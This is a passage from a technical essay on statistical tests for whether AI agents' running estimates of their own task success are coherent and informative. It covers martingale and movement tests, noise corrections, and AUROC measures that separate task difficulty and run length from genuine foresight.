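Other findings are mixed. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that models state different probabilities when the same evidence is presented in a different order. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models reacted to new data more strongly than a rational agent would. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that the correctness of an agent's reported beliefs changed in only 2.1 percent of the 682 cases where the agent changed its action. This is weaker evidence of incoherence, since an agent can change its plan without changing its view of the situation. More encouragingly, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that, for the best models, one stated probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive value of a belief inferred from many answers.

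Even people do not reliably respond to such payments as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a widely used payment rule under which honesty is optimal. When they explained the incentives clearly, error rates exceeded 40 percent, and only 15 percent of participants were consistently truthful. A model that is only prompted receives no payment, so the incentives matter mainly when a developer trains on the score.

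A first trial could therefore omit payments. Researchers could ask an agent for p and a on several hundred tasks, collect q before any decisive result is visible, and compare the Brier loss of q with the predicted (1 − a)p(1 − p). If the loss were no lower on tasks where the agent had reported a high a, its stated expectations of learning would be little use to an operator.

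## What the pattern of revisions can and cannot show

A grader can also check an agent's successive estimates against each other. An agent that expects to be less confident in an hour already has a reason to be less confident now, so a rational agent cannot predict which way its next revision will go on average. Economists and statisticians have built tests on this rule, and several recent papers apply them to language models. A grader can use these tests without knowing anything about the task, and they are good at exposing incoherent revisions. Like the test for news described earlier, though, they cannot distinguish foresight from tracking.

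### The martingale property

If an agent uses its information correctly, its estimate at step t is c_t = E[Y | h_t], because the expected value of a 0-or-1 outcome is the probability of a 1. The history at the next step, h_{t+1}, contains everything in h_t plus something new. By the law of iterated expectations, averaging the better-informed forecast over everything the new information might be gives back the less-informed forecast:

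E[c_{t+1} | h_t] = E[ E[Y | h_{t+1}] | h_t ] = E[Y | h_t] = c_t.

A sequence with this property is a martingale. Agent B's estimates at step 1, for example, average 0.3, the same as its first estimate.

The rule applies to the average revision, not the typical one. Suppose a task has three stages, each with a 50 percent chance of failure, and the agent knows this. Its estimate of success starts at 0.125 and doubles after each stage it passes, or drops to 0 when a stage fails. Every revision in a successful run is upward, so a grader who looked only at successes would wrongly conclude that a rational agent's estimates drift. The test has to include all the runs, with each run's outcome added as a final estimate of 0 or 1. A drift in the average over all runs breaks the rule, whether it is a steady loss of confidence, as on the coding tasks described earlier, or a rise from early estimates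 that were deliberately low.

### Two tests

One test regresses each revision on the estimate before it:

c_{t+1} − c_t = α + βc_t + error.

For a rational agent, both α and β are zero, because the average revision is zero at every value of c_t. A positive slope β means high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which is called entrenchment. A negative slope means estimates tend to move back towards the middle, as they do after an overreaction. The intercept α matters too, because an agent that cuts every estimate by 0.05 has a slope of zero but an intercept of −0.05.

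The other test comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement by the sum of squared revisions, and uncertainty by c(1 − c), which is largest at 0.5. For a single step, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(c_{t+1} − c_t)² − [c_t(1 − c_t) − c_{t+1}(1 − c_{t+1})] = (2c_t − 1)(c_t − c_{t+1}).

At step t the first factor on the right is already known and the second averages zero, so their product averages zero. Over any stretch of a run, expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so an agent that keeps revising its estimate should, on average, be learning a corresponding amount. If the path ends at 0 or 1, the expected total movement is c_0(1 − c_0), as mentioned earlier.

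Augenblick and Rabin found that the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty was 1.20 among 3,408 people forecasting 291 geopolitical events, meaning their forecasts moved 20 percent too much. The excess looks like a personal trait, because its correlation between the first and second halves of a year was 0.71 among people who forecast often. The baseball website FanGraphs has an algorithm that looks up how often teams won from similar positions in the past. The algorithm's ratio was 0.93.

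The test can miss predictable revisions. At c_t = 0.5, the right-hand side of the formula is zero whatever happens next, so an agent that always moves from 0.5 to 0.75 passes. Opposite errors can also cancel. In betting on sports events, Augenblick and Rabin found too much movement early and too little late, with the total close to balanced. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) therefore sorts revisions by a known indicator of how strong the evidence was. For agents, it makes sense to run the test separately for early and late steps and to check the average revision too.

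### Five agents

Agents A, B and C from the earlier example all start at 0.3, and the result appears at step 2. Two more agents, D and E, notice what B notices but distort their reports before the result appears. D adds 0.15 to every estimate, and E reports the midpoint between its belief and 0.5. The last column shows how much each agent's Brier score at step 1 improves on a tracking baseline of 0.3.

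| Agent | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Average last revision | Slope of last revision | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tracks | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 | none | 0 |
| B: foresees | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| C: guesses | 0.460 | 0.210 | 0 | −1 | −0.125 |
| D: foresees, adds 0.15 | 0.233 | 0.248 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.103 |
| E: foresees, too cautious | 0.158 | 0.240 | −0.10 | 1 | 0.084 |

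(A's slope is undefined here because its earlier estimate never varies. On a mixture of tasks with different success rates, it would be zero.)

Agent A passes the tests without foreseeing anything, because its expected movement of 0.21 equals its initial uncertainty. Agent B's movement also totals 0.21, with 0.125 at step 1 and 0.085 at step 2. The tests detect Agent C's random guesses but do not distinguish A from B. Coherent revision is necessary for ideal forecasting but does not guarantee foresight.

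An agent can even pass while ignoring evidence it has seen. Augenblick and Rabin note that someone who overlooks a signal has the same beliefs as a rational person who never received it, so the equality still holds. An agent that answers 0.3 until the end of every run, regardless of its test results, therefore passes just as A does. A grader can catch some of this neglect by adding test results the agent has already seen to the regression, because nothing a rational agent already knows should predict its next revision. If failed tests at step 10 predict a lower estimate at step 15, the agent was slow to use them. Agent A would also pass this stricter test.

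An agent that fails the tests can still be useful. D and E both break the martingale rule, but their estimates are far more informative than A's. Their errors are consistent, so a grader with enough past runs can learn to read D's 0.95 as 0.8 and E's 0.275 as 0.05, after which their estimates match B's. No correction can do this for A, so an operator who can recalibrate should prefer a biased agent with foresight to a coherent one without it.

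Forgetting produces a less obvious failure. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who remembers only the latest signal. Suppose each signal is right 75 percent of the time and both outcomes start out equally likely. The forecaster says 0.75 or 0.25 after each signal and is perfectly calibrated, because 75 percent of the events given a 0.75 happen. But the forecast flips after 37.5 percent of signals, which adds an average of 0.094 to movement per signal, while uncertainty never falls. A coding agent whose early history no longer fits in its context could behave like this. It would be reporting honestly and its estimates would be fairly useful, but the excess movement would show that it was losing evidence it once had.

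### Entrenchment during reasoning

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the regression to language models and named its slope the Martingale Score. It tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper. The models reasoned step by step, and a judge model assigned a probability to the answer after each step.

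The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.103 on contested opinions and 0.086 on papers. With a slope of 0.103, a reasoning step that starts from 0.9 moves the estimate about 0.08 further upwards, on average, than one that starts from 0.1. The effect is per step, so it can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to question their own views made almost no difference overall. Having two copies of a model debate seemed to help on forecasts, where none of the 18 slopes was significantly different from zero.

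On forecasting questions, combinations with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores. This is a correlation across different models and prompts, so it doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors, and He and colleagues did not show the same link for paper reviews. The slopes may also partly reflect how the judge's own estimates change, because its instructions were to give its own probability as an independent observer. Other judge models gave similar ratings, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78, but they had the same instructions.

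He and colleagues suggest that developers could train models on this score. Training on the score alone would be a mistake, because a model can get a perfect score by never revising anything. Developers would at least have to check that accuracy improved too.

### How noise imitates overreaction

Suppose a rational agent's belief stays at 0.7 throughout a run, but the number it writes down varies randomly around 0.7. After it writes 0.8, its next number will probably be lower, and after it writes 0.6, the next will probably be higher. Its estimates therefore keep returning to the middle, just as they would if it overreacted to every result.

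The effect on both tests can be large. Let σ² be the variance of the noise. A high error in c_t raises the earlier estimate and lowers the revision that follows, so the slope for a rational agent tends not to zero but to

−σ² / (variance of true beliefs + σ²).

If the standard deviation is 0.2 for true beliefs and 0.1 for the noise, the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2, about twice the size of the largest average slope that He and colleagues reported. At each step, noise also adds twice its variance, or 0.02, to the gap between movement and the fall in uncertainty. Over ten steps this adds 0.20, nearly as much as the 0.21 of genuine movement expected from an agent whose first estimate is 0.3.

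Rounding is usually less of a problem. In one simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, rounding to the nearest 5 percent left the movement ratio at about 1.00, and rounding to the nearest 10 percent raised it to 1.09. They also question whether large random swings should count as measurement error, since the swings may be real changes of mind. An operator who acts on each stated number has reason to agree, because a wild estimate does the same damage whatever its cause. But the cause matters to a developer who wants to know whether the agent misreads evidence or only reports unstable numbers.

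*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* offers a correction for each test. For the slope, it uses the estimate from one step further back:

corrected slope = Cov(c_{t+1} − c_t, c_{t−1}) / Cov(c_t, c_{t−1}).

The error in c_{t−1} is unrelated to the errors in the two later estimates, so it no longer creates a false slope. The correction for movement relies on two consecutive revisions sharing one noisy estimate, whose error pushes them in opposite directions. For a rational agent, the product of the two revisions therefore averages −σ², and multiplying that average by −2 gives the amount to subtract from each step. In 300 simulated campaigns by a rational agent with added noise, the correction changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

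Both corrections assume that errors at different steps are unrelated. This is doubtful for estimates written into a running log, because an agent that can see its last answer may repeat the error. The movement correction can also remove real faults, because an agent that overreacts at one step and recovers at the next produces the same opposing revisions as noise. A more direct method is to ask several copies of the agent for an estimate from the same history. Half the average squared difference between two copies' answers estimates σ², without any assumption about what happens from step to step.

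With these corrections, the biochemical study found the overreaction mentioned earlier. It gave five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, optimization tasks such as finding the best conditions for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of experiments and then received the measured results. A judge model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated the probability that the tested model assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best combination. At every step, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty and the slope was negative. This held whether the prompt gave the full chemical details, replaced the names with generic labels or disguised the task completely. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds. Beliefs inferred from the chosen experiments showed a similar pattern, which makes it less likely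 that the judge created the effect.

Noise can't explain why this result is the opposite of entrenchment. Noise pushes slopes down, so the positive slopes that He and colleagues found are, if anything, too small, and correcting them would widen the gap. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Their models reasoned without new evidence, while the biochemical models got new data every round. An agent on a long run does both, and it could plausibly become entrenched between tests and then overreact to the next result. Neither paper measured an agent's estimates of its own success, so this remains a guess.

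Other experiments suggest that coherence changes over a sequence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small open model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its previous answers. Its average probabilities should have stayed the same because it received no new evidence, but they drifted for roughly the first five answers before settling. A grader who asks for an estimate at every step might see a similar drift, unrelated to the task, at the start of a run. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) found the opposite trend in games against an opponent, where belief updates matched rational updates less and less as the interaction went on.

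Better handling of evidence doesn't guarantee better forecasts. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from successive clues, and their updates sometimes matched the ideal ones. But they were not reliably better at predicting outcomes that depended on that quantity.

### Forecasts of time and cost

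An agent estimating time or cost may give a whole probability distribution at each step, and checking only its average can miss errors in the spread. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, developed the first test of calibration for a sequence of such forecasts of one event. They call a sequence calibrated if each forecast gives the correct distribution of the outcome, given all the forecasts so far. They prove that a sequence is calibrated exactly when every probability in the distributions has the martingale property, with the outcome added to the end of the sequence.

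The test draws a random value from the agent's next forecast and finds its position in the current one. For example, if the draw from an agent's second forecast of its running time is 6 hours, and its first forecast gave a 40 percent chance of 6 hours or less, the position is 0.4. No forecast follows the last one, so there the test uses the actual running time instead of a draw. If the sequence of forecasts is calibrated, the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of each other.

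In one of Wilkinson and Ferro's examples, a forecaster always gets the average right but gives a standard deviation twice as large as it should be. Revisions of the average look perfect, while the positions bunch around the middle. The bunching is slight when many steps remain, so a grader would need many runs to see it then.

This test has the same weakness as the simpler ones, which is that only the final position depends on what happened. Wilkinson and Ferro note that a coherent set of forecasts for one event would probably pass even if the tester compared it with the outcome of an unrelated event. An agent could likewise revise its estimates faultlessly even if it had misunderstood the task.

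### How many runs a test needs

A single run is occasionally enough to show that an agent's estimates move too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 0.5 and ends at certainty has at most a 5 percent chance of total movement above 2.07. Six switches between 0.2 and 0.8 already add up to 2.16.

Most faults are milder and take many runs to detect. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who received signals that were right 75 percent of the time and counted how often the movement test flagged them. The weights below multiply the evidence on a log-odds scale, and a weight of 1 is correct.

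| Forecaster | 10 paths | 30 paths | 100 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Gives new evidence a weight of 1.2 | 10% | 23% | 62% |
| Gives new evidence a weight of 0.85 | 13% | 25% | 63% |
| Gives earlier beliefs a weight of 0.95 | 9% | 25% | 70% |
| Starts at 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

A hundred runs is therefore a sensible minimum, and by a rough calculation 200 would be enough to detect the first two biases about 90 percent of the time. No realistic number of runs helps much in detecting the wrong starting estimate, so a grader has to find it by scoring initial commitments against outcomes.

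Small samples can also produce false alarms. When signals were right 95 percent of the time, the test wrongly flagged rational forecasters in 35 percent of 10-path samples but only 5 percent of 100-path samples. Coding runs that depend on one decisive test result probably resemble this case. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when total movement across all paths is at least 3, which takes about 15 runs for an agent that starts at 0.3. Meeting that threshold makes the statistical approximation reasonable but doesn't give the test much power.

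The regression can require even more data. Its standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the revisions, divided by the standard deviation of the earlier estimates and by the square root of the number of independent observations. If the two standard deviations are equal, detecting a slope of 0.04 with 80 percent probability requires about 4,900 observations, while detecting a slope of 0.2 requires about 200.

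Asking an agent for an estimate after every tool call is not a way to reach such numbers, because the estimates from one run, even 70 of them, are not independent. They share one outcome, and if the agent has misread the specification, the mistake affects all of them. Augenblick and Rabin give an example in which even a rational forecaster would appear irrational. A version for agents is a run in which a server might crash at any of 100 steps, with a 50 percent chance that it survives them all. If the server survives, a rational agent's estimate of that outcome rises from 0.5 to 1 in tiny steps. Its total movement, the sum of its squared revisions, is under 0.003, compared with an average of 0.25 over all runs. A test that treated the 100 revisions as independent would reject this rational agent with great confidence.

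A safer method is to calculate each run's total movement minus its total fall in uncertainty, then average that figure over runs. If several runs share a task, the grader should group them by task when estimating the average's uncertainty, since ten runs on each of 20 tasks may provide little more information than one run on each. Augenblick and Rabin grouped their human data by both person and event for this reason. The biochemical study resampled whole datasets first, then models, prompts and repeated runs. It has thousands of reasoning traces, but its small number of datasets limits how far its results generalize.

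## Separating foresight from task difficulty, elapsed steps and general doubt

An agent may give successful runs higher estimates than failed ones because it recognizes easy tasks, because long runs often fail and it lowers its estimates as a run gets longer, or because it detects that this particular attempt is going well. Only the third is foresight about the attempt, and an operator needs it to decide whether to stop a run and restart the same task. An ordinary AUROC doesn't separate these three explanations. An agent can also grow more doubtful in every run as the work goes on, which often improves its Brier score and calibration without helping it rank successful runs above failed ones.

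### A step counter that predicts success

Suppose an agent attempts a task twice, succeeding once in two steps and failing once after four. A program with no information about the task scores each step by minus its number, so step 1 gets −1 and step 4 gets −4. To calculate AUROC over steps, the grader compares every step of the successful run with every step of the failed one. Each comparison is worth one point if the successful run's step has the higher score and half a point if the scores tie.

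| | Failed run, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run, step 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successful run, step 2 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |

The total is 6 points out of 8, an AUROC of 0.75. In general, if successes take n steps and failures take m, with n no larger than m, the counter's AUROC is 1 − n/(2m). In the earlier example, with 20-step successes and 100-step failures, it is 0.90. If the grader compares only steps 1 and 2, which both runs reached, the counter's AUROC drops to 0.5.

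In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent. Much of this reflects difficulty, since hard tasks take more steps and fail more often. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. That comparison is also confounded, because the more successful agents tended to spend more of their steps on checking. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the data can't show whether an agent's failures run longer than its successes on the same task.

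Failed runs are not always longer than successful ones. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports longer failed runs on all its datasets but one, and describes a small model that tends to give up early on hard tasks. Among the computer-use agents in *Fara-1.5* (2026), very short runs usually failed because the agent answered too soon, while many other failed runs reached the 100-step limit. A grader therefore has to measure how well step count alone predicts failure for each combination of agent, task set and step limit.

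*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) leaves step counts out of its method for estimating confidence because they predict failure "for spurious reasons". Step counts still belong in the tracking baseline used to grade the agent's estimates, because an operator can see them without asking the agent.

### Four AUROC measures

Hathidara defines four AUROC measures that differ only in which estimates the grader compares. Every step inherits the outcome of its run.

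- *Pooled* AUROC compares every step of every successful run with every step of every failed run.
- *Between-task* AUROC first replaces each estimate with the average for its task, so that all steps of one task tie.
- *Within-task* AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over tasks.
- *Step-matched* within-task AUROC compares only estimates that the agent made at the same step of the same task.

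The within-task measures require repeated attempts, and only tasks with at least one success and one failure count.

An invented example shows how little we can learn from the first two. An agent attempts an easy task 50 times and succeeds 40 times, then attempts a hard task 50 times and succeeds 10 times. Successful runs take two steps and failed runs take four. The step counter again gives each step a score of minus its number. A "task reader" always estimates 0.8 on the easy task and 0.2 on the hard one. An "attempt reader" doesn't distinguish between the tasks, but it gives a high estimate in 80 percent of successful runs and 20 percent of failed ones, and its estimate stays the same throughout each run.

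| Forecaster | Pooled | Between-task | Within-task | Step-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step counter | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Task reader | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attempt reader | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When a grader compares estimates only between runs of the same task, an agent that bases its estimates on task difficulty alone scores no better than chance. An agent that only counts elapsed steps still beats chance, until the grader also restricts the comparison to estimates made at the same step.

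All three forecasters score 0.80 on the between-task measure here, although Hathidara describes it as capturing difficulty alone. The step counter gets this score because runs on the hard task are longer, which lowers its average there. The attempt reader gets it because more attempts at the easy task look promising. A grader can check whether an agent recognises a hard task when it sees one by looking at the estimates from the first step, before any feedback has arrived.

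### Training an agent on eventual outcomes

Hathidara used these measures to find out what an agent learns when training rewards it for predicting its own success. The agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked in the three environments described earlier (household tasks, text adventures and online shopping). At each step it chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole run would succeed. A confidence of c earned it 1 − (c − Y)², in addition to other reward terms, so high confidence early in a failed run reduced its reward even if the action at that step was sensible.

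In one version of the training, which used recorded runs, pooled AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.681 on the household tasks, from 0.578 to 0.722 in the text adventures and from 0.462 to 0.850 in the shop. Step number and output length alone did better than the trained agent in the first two settings. Each game had only one recording, so Hathidara could not compare attempts at the same task.

The exact reward formula made little difference to AUROC in the shop. Six formulas gave values between 0.820 and 0.882, including the plain distance |c − Y|, which rewards exaggeration. Proper scoring may still be necessary, because AUROC doesn't change when exaggerated estimates stay in the same order.

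In the other version, the agent trained on its own live attempts at household tasks, six per task. The training method, group-relative policy optimization, compares the attempts at one task and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. Hathidara tried four variants of the reward and tested the resulting agents on 128 new tasks.

| Measure | Step counter | Before training | After training, four variants |
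|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Pooled, first step | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Between-task, first three steps | about 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Within-task, first three steps | about 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Within-task, all steps | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Step-matched, all steps | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

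Over all steps, the counter beat the agent before training and matched or beat it afterwards. But the counter is useless in the first three steps, where the agent's pooled score improved after training in all four variants. At the first step, this improvement came from ranking different tasks against each other, while the agent's ranking of attempts at the same task stayed close to chance.

Foresight about attempts did not measurably improve on the household tasks, and no variant met the criterion Hathidara had fixed in advance. The evidence is thin, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training. In one variant, the within-task score for the first three steps rose from 0.61, averaged over 20 tasks, to 0.66, averaged over 15, but on the 7 tasks in both averages it fell by 0.09, with an interval from −0.26 to +0.06. The untrained agent already had some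 foresight about attempts, since its step-matched score was 0.63, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.72.

The training method helps explain why the agent learned about tasks. When all six attempts at a task fail, there is no success to compare them with. The attempts with the lowest confidence get the highest reward, so training lowers confidence on that task at every step, including the first. Hathidara concludes that teaching foresight about attempts requires a signal that contrasts successes and failures on the same task.

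Better ranking of tasks still has some practical value. With training, the success rate among the 10 percent of early steps with the highest confidence rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent. But choosing the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence gave a success rate of about 35 or 36 percent both before and after training, compared with 20 percent for all tasks.

The text adventures were the only environment where within-task foresight improved. On tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, the score rose by 0.265 at the first step (interval 0.107 to 0.428) and by 0.070 over the first three steps (0.010 to 0.130), with no gain over whole runs. But the overall within-task score for the first three steps only rose from 0.476 to 0.506, from slightly below chance to about chance. A control agent that Hathidara rewarded for stating its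 confidence in the right format, but not for accuracy, reached 0.517. Hathidara therefore does not attribute the gain to the accuracy reward. In the live shop, both agents succeeded in less than 2 percent of runs, which left almost no successes to compare with failures.

### How much of a high AUROC is task difficulty

A 7-billion-parameter model playing text games is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, examined much larger collections of runs, mostly by coding agents. They mainly tested programs that read the record of a run and predict failure, not the agents' own estimates, but the same confounds apply. Their starting point is that pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

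pooled = w × (AUROC for pairs of runs with the same model and task) + (1 − w) × (AUROC for all other pairs).

In their collections w, the share of pairs from the same task, was at most 0.0007, because two runs picked at random across hundreds of tasks almost never share one. If a predictor improved from guessing to perfect on same-task pairs and didn't change on the others, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004. Real foresight about attempts would also improve predictions on the other pairs, as it does for the attempt reader, but the pooled AUROC can't show where the improvement came from.

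In 80,036 runs by three Llama models, a predictor that knew only how often each model failed at each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Within tasks it scored exactly 0.5. A predictor that read the run itself did much worse on the pooled measure and slightly better within tasks:

| Turns the predictor had read | Pooled | Within-task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
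| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The within-task score also rose over the first ten turns when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues kept only runs of at least ten turns, so the loss of shorter runs doesn't explain the increase.

The signal was weaker for stronger models. In 67,074 runs by the larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, where 0.5 is chance. Across 17 models in another collection, AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Weak agents may well fail in more obvious ways, but this is only a correlation, since the models differ in more than ability. Classifiers trained on models' internal activations did little better early in a run, averaging about 0.51 within tasks.

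Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also ran a version of the two-regression test for genuine updating, using the results of other attempts at the same task as the baseline. The baseline alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.894 and a Brier score of 0.103. Adding the complete record of the current run raised the AUROC to 0.923 and left the Brier score at 0.103. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports that pooled AUROC can stay high even when a method estimates the difficulty of individual tasks poorly.

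The distinction affects how an operator should spend money. In replays of recorded runs under a fixed token budget, choosing tasks by estimated difficulty and cost solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as taking them in turn. Adding a monitor that aborted unpromising runs after five turns did not help. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that such a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 to be worth using, though the figure depends on the budget and the tasks.

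Their data also suggest how large a test has to be. With ten attempts per task and 142 tasks that had both outcomes, they could reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55. Getting that many such tasks takes planning, because an agent may succeed or fail on every attempt at a task. If it succeeds with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both outcomes is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For q = 0.1, that is 18 percent with two attempts and 65 percent with ten.

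### Doubt that falls on every run alike

Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates over the course of runs on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding software changes. A second copy of the working model gave each estimate, so the results show how well a model judges a log or a patch, not what the working agent would have estimated. The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC after the slash.

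| Model and success rate | Before | 25% of run | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.63 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.87 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.17 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.55 |

Confidence fell during the run in 97 percent of Claude's runs and 71 percent of GPT's. The fall did almost nothing to distinguish successes from failures, whose average estimates stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout. Claude's estimates even fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (0.46) than in runs that failed (0.38). The average then rose from 0.17 to 0.61 when the copy saw a finished patch. The copy's earlier doubt may have been a reaction to unfinished work, which any run has three quarters of the way through,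 but the prompt also changed.

GPT's calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last of the three checkpoints, while its AUROC was 0.53 at both. The better calibration alone doesn't show that GPT had learned something, because a forecaster with no information can get the same kind of improvement. If 35 percent of runs succeed, lowering a constant estimate from 0.67 to 0.47 improves the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24.

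A grader can separate general doubt from useful doubt by comparing how far estimates drop in successful and failed runs. If the average drop is D_S in successes and D_F in failures, the gap between the two groups widens by D_F − D_S, so a uniform drop leaves it unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues applied this comparison to their bug-hunting prompt, measuring how far the estimate for each patch fell from the estimate under the ordinary review prompt.

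| Model | Drop in successes | Drop in failures | Gap widens by | AUROC, ordinary to bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.55 to 0.64 |

The prompt made all of GPT's estimates more cautious, which rescaling could have done just as well. For Gemini and Claude, it seems to have uncovered some real faults, but the difference between successes and failures is not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09, respectively). The same subtraction for Claude's decline during the run gives 0.38 − 0.46 = −0.08, so the gap between successes and failures moved in the wrong direction.

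The gap between the average estimates for successful and failed runs can mislead if used alone. Suppose successes average 0.8 and failures 0.6, and the agent then halves every estimate. The averages fall to 0.4 and 0.3, so the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, but the runs stay in the same order. A grader should also check AUROC, which depends only on that order.

Surprisingly, estimates made before the work ranked tasks better than estimates made after it for all three models in the study, by 0.04 for GPT, 0.09 for Claude and 0.02 for Gemini. But the intervals are wide. Claude's run from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Kaddour and colleagues say only that early estimates tend to do better. Agreement among the three models is weak support. If timing made no difference, three independent results would still all point the same way a quarter of the time, and these results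 aren't fully independent because the models worked on the same 100 tasks.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes a reviewer stop thinking about what could go wrong. In one of their examples, a model initially estimated a 45 percent chance of success because the agent seemed unlikely to find a particular setting name without outside documentation. After the model read the patch, its estimate rose to 82 percent, but the patch failed. The explanation is reasonable, but with one run per task, the study can't separate task difficulty from the quality of an attempt.

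The checkpoints also leak run length, because the amount of text in the first quarter of a run indicates how long the run will be. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this effect with a published failure predictor, whose AUROC was 0.63 at the 25 percent point but 0.57 at a fixed turn where it had read about as much text. Final length alone scored 0.61. If anything, the leak makes Kaddour and colleagues' negative result more striking, because the copies had this hint and still ranked GPT's runs at close to chance.

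### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself for estimates after each tool call and once more after submitting. They told the agent that they were judging the accuracy of these estimates, not its success at the task. The 499 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs. They tested ten model settings, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 twice because it ran both with and without extended reasoning.

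Most models' estimates did not improve as the agents became familiar with the tasks, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten settings ranked tasks significantly better after submitting than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

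The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Barkan and colleagues explain that these models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, then slowly gained confidence on the rest. For several of these models, AUROC recovered when they reflected on the submitted answer. AUROC improved over the run in every OpenAI setting except GPT-5.1 with reasoning.

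Part of this rise and fall could come from how the study handled finished runs. If an agent submitted after 20 calls, the study used its last estimate for every later step up to 70. This keeps the same tasks in every comparison, but it also compares final estimates from short runs with midway estimates from long ones. Suppose an agent always says 0.6 while working and 0.9 when it finishes, and that successes finish at step 20 and failures at step 60. Its AUROC is 0.5 at step 10, 1.0 at step 30 and 0.5 again at step 70, although it has no foresight. Carrying estimates forward in this way can't explain why the Sonnet models ended up below their starting value.

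A grader can check for this by comparing only runs that are still going, or by giving the tracking baseline a variable for whether the run has finished. Either correction could change the results for the OpenAI models too.

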